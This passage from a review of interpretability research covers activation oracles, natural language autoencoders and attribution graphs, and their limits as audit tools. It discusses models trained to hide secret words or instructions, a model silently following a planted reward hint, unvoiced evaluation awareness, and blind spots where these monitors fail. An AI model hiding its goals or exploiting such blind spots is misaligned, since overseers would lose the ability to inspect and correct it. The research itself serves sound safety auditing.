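
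The researchers then tested whether the oracles could recover things that appeared nowhere in the text. The Taboo test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They told each model to say its word, recorded the activations and asked the oracle what the word was.

| Test | What the oracle had to recover | Oracle | Comparison |
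|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model |
| PersonaQA | Facts about invented people, learned in fine-tuning | About 14% on open models, 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 5% for an untrained copy of the open models |
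| Fine-tuning audit | The kind of bad advice a model had learned to give | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier method |

The oracles' skill carried over to these altered models, whose activations they had not seen in training. But an oracle with 21% accuracy is usually wrong, and a simple prompting trick worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, are not trained to express uncertainty, and give answers that don't explain any mechanism. A correct answer shows only that the secret word can be decoded from the activations, not how it shapes the model's hints.

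### The round trip in a natural language autoencoder

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by using the activation itself to check the answer. If a description captures an activation well, it should be possible to rebuild the activation from the description. Their method works as follows:

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record an activation *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
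2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt in which *h* takes the place of one word. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads the description without seeing *h* or the original text, and outputs a reconstruction *ĥ*. It is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that *h* came from.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

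This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs minimise, with a short English text in place of the list of latents. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, because the right output is known. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that produced the best reconstructions.

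Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The *h̄* in the denominator is the mean activation, so an FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean every time, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

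The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Verbalisers that started as plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as FVE rose. The researchers therefore warm-started both the verbaliser and the reconstructor. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable.

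The two copies might develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor probably got most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

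### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case a user wrote entirely in English and the model replied in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might seem to explain the reply.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over the prompt, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the word "vodka" had appeared. They found the same pattern in five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply began. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

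Reading the model's activations indicated that it represented the user as a native speaker of some other language, but did not show that this representation caused the reply or where the representation came from.

The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian. This showed that the reply did not depend on the word "vodka".

In the descriptions, the model also seemed to focus heavily on inferring the user's "real" language from slight cues, which it could have learned to do if its training data rewarded it. This led the researchers to a more specific hypothesis. They suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and when they searched the data, they found such examples.

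Of all the steps, finding the faulty data came closest to establishing a cause, in this case what in training produced the habit. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues describe it as corroborating their hypothesis, which seems right. A decisive test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether it still switched languages. Testing whether the representation of a Russian speaker caused this particular reply would take a different experiment, such as steering against that representation while the model reads the prompt.

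A Russian reply to an English prompt could have come from mismatched training data, mislabelled documents or a simple association between vodka and Russian. The NLA made mismatched data stand out as the explanation, and the researchers could not easily have asked an oracle about that possibility before they had thought of it.

### Editing a description to change the model

The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene. A researcher can edit a description, turn both versions back into activations and steer with the difference:

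*Δ* = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. The subtraction matters because reconstructions are imperfect, and errors that both versions share cancel out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and then steered the model at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

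Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. The weak effect in Opus may mean the NLA was applied to a layer where the plan mattered less.

Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to say "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The researchers designed another experiment to avoid this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that said even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of the activation at the end of the reward statement, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two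 descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit did not include any odd number, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influences the choice, but do not think the experiment shows that it is a belief. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised.

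Their reading is hard to rule out without another control, in which a researcher makes the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation and steers with the resulting difference. If that worked just as well, the effect would come from the edit rather than the original description. Steering with a random vector is not enough to test this, because a random vector does not encode anything about penalties.

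### Confabulation

Verbalisers also confabulate, meaning that they describe things that are not there. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention them, but the error was close to the truth because the text did concern that period.

This is typical. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of what happens when the warm start is unreliable, 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. The most specific claims are the most likely to be false, so specificity is not a good reason to trust a claim.

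Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, which they found were more often true. They also found, by deleting claims one at a time, that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. All these checks concerned claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. It is uncertain whether the same rules of thumb apply to a claim that the model suspects a trick, because nobody can verify that claim in the same way.

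The warm start is one possible source of confabulation, because it trains the verbaliser on another model's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Joint training removed the sentence within 100 iterations, presumably because it took up limited space without describing the activation.

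False descriptions were much harder to remove. The researchers had Claude write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text but wrong. After joint training, the NLA had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal warm start, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Even with the normal warm start, joint training lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

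Part of the explanation may be that Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score may therefore depend on a small part of the description, so errors in the rest may have little effect on it.

These results come from a small, old model and only 20,000 training documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate despite a lower FVE (0.61), so FVE is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

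Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, attribute part of the problem to scoring a single guess at the activation. Suppose one description implies that a point is equally likely to be one mile east or one mile west of a town, and another implies the same for north and south. In both cases the best single guess is the town and the expected error is one mile, so the two descriptions get the same score even though they say different things. They instead trained the verbaliser to narrow down the whole range of activations that fit its description. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of confabulation.

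Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once. They tested whether NLAs could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that a model had silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

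Even a description without false claims might not explain anything. Philosophers of language have long noted that a description can pick out the right thing without being accurate. "The man drinking champagne" may help someone find the right guest at a party even if he is drinking apple juice, and it doesn't explain why he came. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does in the model.

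In an NLA, one copy of the model writes the description and another, the reconstructor, tests it, but the two were trained together. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with interventions on the Dallas question, where swapping a "Texas" feature for a "California" one should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. That result depends on how the model behaves, so it can show that the explanation is wrong. They fear that regulators will treat NLA descriptions as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

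In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a version of this argument. For each of 40 conversations, he compared an activation's own description with descriptions of eight activations from other conversations, using the reconstructor to turn each description back into an activation. In all 320 comparisons, the activation's own description produced the reconstruction closer to the original.

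He then compared each description with an equally fluent version that differed only in one false claim. The original won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Neutral paraphrasing changed the reconstruction very little, so a private code is an unlikely explanation.

The sample is too small to show that NLAs cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, because the result is also compatible with a true rate above 70%. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's own description as the true one, but NLAs make many false claims. If the claim he altered was already false, there was no particular reason to expect the reconstructor to favour it. The contrast with 320 out of 320 is still striking, and it fits the training loss, which never requires the verbaliser to choose between two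 similar accounts of the same activation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise rejects reconstruction quality as a measure of faithfulness and judges descriptions claim by claim. It uses artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the verbaliser as a black box that might infer things the activation does not encode, and they advise using other methods to confirm its descriptions. In one case, a model ignored the wrong result of a rigged calculator and reported the right answer. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing the influence of internal features on the output. They have also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises it is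 being tested but doesn't say so.

### What an activation adds to the transcript

A verbaliser's report that a user is angry may come from the model's representation of the user. It may instead come from text inversion, in which the verbaliser recovers the user's words from the activation and infers the anger from them. Anyone with the transcript could make the same inference without looking inside the model.

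A target model computes its activations from the text and its weights. An activation therefore contains information beyond the transcript only when it reflects something from the weights, such as a fact the model learned in training or its particular interpretation of the text. Researchers call this privileged information.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for privileged information, meaning information not available from the text, by giving a verbaliser the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the activation descriptions added nothing to what the verbaliser could learn from the text. They also devised PersonaQA, where the text contains only an invented person's name and the other facts about that person exist only in the model's weights. LatentQA models did not perform statistically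 significantly better than chance on PersonaQA.

The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained did better on the group's own version of PersonaQA, though still not well. Part of the difficulty may come from the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Facts that a model can use for only some kinds of question may be hard for any method to read from one layer.

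Most evaluations of NLAs don't settle the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track training. Claims that models can report on their own states raise a similar problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

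*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that verbalisers do read activations. The researchers did arithmetic on activations, for instance subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman". No text had produced the resulting vector. Across four open models, the NLA's descriptions contained the expected word, here "queen", 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never the subtracted one. When the NLAs were given the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model, their descriptions named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The NLAs did less well than the best methods at identifying models trained on harmful advice.

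### Difficulty on safety tasks

Secret words make convenient tests, but safety researchers usually want to know why an ordinary model is doing something. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tried the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues on such questions and found them of little use. An automated judge rated 49.4% of the answers to one set of questions as vague or generic. In another case, the target model was calculating how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, but the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

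One of their experiments controlled for text inversion. The researchers wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with something missing. For example, one prompt gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about the incomplete puzzles. The oracle therefore had to interpret the same words whether or not the model's puzzle was complete.

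In 53 of the 54 pairs, the oracle gave both cases the same verdict on whether information was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was not. This suggests that its answers depended on the words rather than on whether the model had the information it needed. But the activations at such bland phrases may not encode whether information is missing. Training a probe on the same activations would show whether they do.

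Jakkli and colleagues compared an oracle with a probe at detecting sycophancy, using cases where a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. Given the model's whole response, the oracle separated these cases from others with an AUROC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.77, but the researchers caution that this is probably too high because they tested the probe on its own training data. They also caution that there were only about 20 prompts.

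They also found that an oracle could sometimes answer without any activations. Chinese models may refuse to state facts about politically sensitive events, but an oracle built from the same model already contains those facts, and it answered at least as well without activations as with them. A correct answer about what a model is hiding may therefore come from the oracle's own weights.

The oracles were more useful in a few settings. They detected steering towards a pirate persona that was too weak to show in the model's text. In a test with only 15 questions, they also chose the right reason for a change in the model's reasoning from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same few words. Jakkli and colleagues remain optimistic about the approach and blame the training data for many of the oracles' problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026)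 partly supports this view. Its changes included training on text written by the target model, reading several layers and using a better set of conversations. Together they modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and hallucination.

### Blind spots and confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can get worse at reading a model after training on that model's activations. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on activations from these versions.

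An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time when tested on models that gave hints and had been trained only on the Taboo game. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The 94% is much higher than the 21% reported by Karvonen and colleagues, probably in part because Bersia and Gaintseva also recorded activations while the model was giving hints. An oracle's success rate clearly depends a great deal on how it is tested.

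A probe could still find the hidden word inside the failing oracles. In their summary of the work, *When activation oracles learn not to read*, Bersia and Gaintseva report that ablating the oracle's mid-to-late layers restored its ability to name the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout training and never helped to distinguish one right answer from another. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse outright. An auditor can reduce the risk by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model, provided that version does not already have the trait in question.

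An auditor also wants to know how likely an oracle's answer is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating this for four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination. A confidence estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

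Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. One oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct and an incorrect answer about the hidden word "blue". When the researchers instead asked each question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer came up, the correct answer got 75% and the incorrect one 10%. For free-text answers, this frequency was the best-calibrated measure of confidence.

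Scoring a list of 20 candidate words worked even better, more than doubling one oracle's accuracy. But someone investigating an unexplained behaviour rarely has a list that is sure to contain the answer. Repeated sampling needs no list, but it may not expose a blind spot, because the oracles that failed in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments were usually confident.

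## Attribution graphs: tracing the steps from prompt to answer

A verbaliser describes a single activation, but it does not show which earlier activations produced it or what the model then does with it. Researchers look for those connections with attribution graphs, which map the estimated influences between a model's internal features, from the words of one prompt to one word of the answer. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

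### Building a version of the model that can be traced

MLPs are a large part of what makes a model hard to trace. Their neurons are nonlinear, so there is no simple way to divide the credit for an MLP's output among its inputs. SAEs do not solve this, because they re-express the activations at one point and leave the MLP's computation unchanged. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself by turning the same input into a small number of active features and predicting the MLP's output from them.

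Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the third MLP, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁→₃ *a*₁ + *W*₂→₃ *a*₂ + *W*₃→₃ *a*₃

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers and each *W* is a table of learned weights. Training minimises a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as for an SAE, but the target is the MLP's output. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

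Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next word half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms, constants equal to the transcoder's errors on that prompt, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream.

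After these adjustments, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's words and the error terms. The influence of a source *s* on a target *t* is

influence = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w*ₛₜ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of *s*. Suppose that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, that a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25, and that error terms add 0.5. The input to "Texas" is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and "Dallas" supplies two thirds of it.

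Even a short prompt can produce millions of such influences, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each node by its total influence on the answer, multiplying the shares along each path from the node to the answer and adding the results. If "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to the answer, that path adds one third to the score for "Dallas". Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.

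### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or by using a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin that it memorised from similar sentences in its training data.

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and the word "capital" promotes a group of features they labelled "say a capital". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The hypothesis is therefore that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

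The researchers tested this on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

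Nothing in the prompt favours Sacramento, so the later layers must have used the inserted state features to choose a city. A fixed link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. Lindsey and colleagues also settled on their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to adjust their explanation to fit the results.

The swap shows that the model can get from a represented state to its capital, but not how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer. The shortcut may have been enough to produce "Austin" on its own. The interventions also push features to values they would not normally take. The "California" features may have promoted "Sacramento" partly through a direct connection, since the "Texas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

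The experiment's design guarantees some of its agreement with the graph. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because the graph predicts particular digits. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, and another estimates the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem separate, but the account of how the model computes the last digit is incomplete.

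### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

A major gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention patterns. The researchers freeze these patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph traces this choice to a feature that fires on text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these mattered. The refusal feature that spoiled Haiku's multiple-choice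 answers in the experiment by Goel and colleagues also acted through attention, so an attribution graph would probably have missed its role.

Error terms can hide the rest of the computation. When a user wrote in scrambled letters to ask for password-stealing software, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Since error terms have no inputs and no readable meaning, the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often concerns prompts unlike those the transcoder was trained on.

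The graphs also leave out features that are off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher has to find out why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues did this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first had to suspect that such features existed.

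Each graph covers one prompt, and combining graphs is difficult. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A mechanism that a person would describe in the same words may therefore involve different features on different prompts. The transcoder has weights that apply to every prompt, but many of the large ones have no effect in practice because they connect features that are never active together.

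An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model through different steps. In one case, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder compressed this into fewer steps, which made the graph easier to read but would have misrepresented the original model if the reinforcement was real. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged after that. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem when using these graphs would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

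### Extensions up to 2026

Much of the later work made the method available to more researchers and applied it to more models. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes the graphs and lets users alter features to test them. The interpretability site Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of computation, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced a library for training them at larger scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, although human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph.

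To make attention easier to follow, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used extra training to reduce the number of attention connections in a model before tracing it. The graphs still treat attention as fixed, so they do not explain why the remaining connections formed.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combines tracing and decoding by using attribution graphs to study how a concept that a probe can read arises inside the model. For example, applying this method to a probe for evaluation awareness could suggest which parts of a prompt led the model to represent the prompt as a test.

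### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component to check a causal account, other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, or how much its own output raises the score of the predicted word. They also measured how far the score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

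For most layers and prompts, removing a layer weakened the answer by less than the layer's direct effect, even though removal should also impair later layers that rely on it. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention at layer 18, the attention at layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs normally suppress the leading answer, and they suppressed it less once it had weakened.

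Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined the amount of compensation as

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the component's direct effect

If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Researchers measured this for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, over a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied from token to token. The loss of the same head could be almost fully compensated for on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

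Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, needs no backup component. Before producing scores, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything left. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling hides 38% of the head's contribution.

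Components that normally suppress an answer can also account for self-repair. For a task where GPT-2 small has to supply one of two names, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two attention heads that usually lower the score of the name the model is about to give.

An ablation that changes little therefore shows that the model can produce nearly the same output without the component, but the component may still have contributed to the output in the intact model. Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because they estimate influences in the intact model, but the problem still affects the ablations researchers use to check them. Self-repair also means that removing a component that contributed to a harmful behaviour may leave the behaviour in place.

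### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

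They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own to see whether it still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

They also tried starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. For each version, they searched for neurons that could represent the steps. They tested each match by intervening on the neurons and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

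Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit with an unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there is little behaviour to help distinguish between explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the two algorithms still conflict, because they describe different intermediate computations. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

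Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear how far these results carry over. But the Dallas example has more than one route to the answer, which makes rival explanations likely. If the shortcut and the two-step route could each produce "Austin", a circuit containing only one of them would reproduce the model's answer but omit the other route.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

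In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance, and published the result as a warning. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and fed it 300 film reviews. A probe on the activations could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

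SAEs can mislead in the same way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random copies scored about as well on reconstruction as those for the trained models, and automated descriptions of their latents also scored about as well.

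The probe's success on random BERT is easier to explain than the salmon result. A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so a probe may still pick up words like "terrible" from the activations. In that case, the probe has detected something real about the review, but nothing that the model learned. Comparing against a random network helps measure how much of the score comes from the text alone.

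Méloux and colleagues turned this comparison into a test. They apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* random versions, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

No layer of the trained BERT was significantly better for detecting sentiment than 20 random versions of the model, although every trained layer easily beat guessing. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions. In another model, probes for where places are located beat the random baseline in the final layers.

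The negative result for sentiment is weaker than it sounds. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 if even one random network matches the trained one. The trained network's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers. Testing more random versions would be more informative.

Interventions do not automatically solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network can, in general, find a match even when the network is random. The Sacramento result seems safer because it depends on the model's answer to a factual question, and a random network would not have answered "Austin" to begin with.

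### Proposed remedies

Comparing a trained network with a random one is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They want researchers to test an explanation against explicit alternatives that could also be true, and to treat it as an estimate with some uncertainty. Researchers would first specify which causal questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to score the answers. If several explanations score equally well, researchers should report them all.

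For the Dallas prompt, the model might use the two-step route, the shortcut, or both. Suppressing "Texas" while leaving "Dallas" intact would help distinguish these possibilities, since the model should still lean towards "Austin" if the shortcut is strong. Self-repair would complicate the result, but the expected outcomes still differ between hypotheses.

Whether researchers need a single correct explanation depends on what they want it for. Méloux and colleagues note that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each lets researchers predict and control the behaviour well enough. That seems reasonable for steering a model in familiar conditions, but less so for investigating misbehaviour, because explanations that match on the cases already tested can imply different fixes and different predictions for new cases.

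Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a procedure with five stages:

1. **Probe design:** state the hypotheses in advance, along with what would count against them.
2. **Feature extraction:** find candidate features with SAEs, probes or verbalisers.
3. **Causal validation:** intervene on the candidates to see whether they affect behaviour.
4. **Robustness testing:** repeat the tests with new wording and content.
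5. **Deployment integration:** measure how well the result works as part of a practical safeguard.

Munigety tried patching on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The results confirmed earlier findings about which attention heads matter. Copying in the output of one head alone fully restored the model's preference for the right name.

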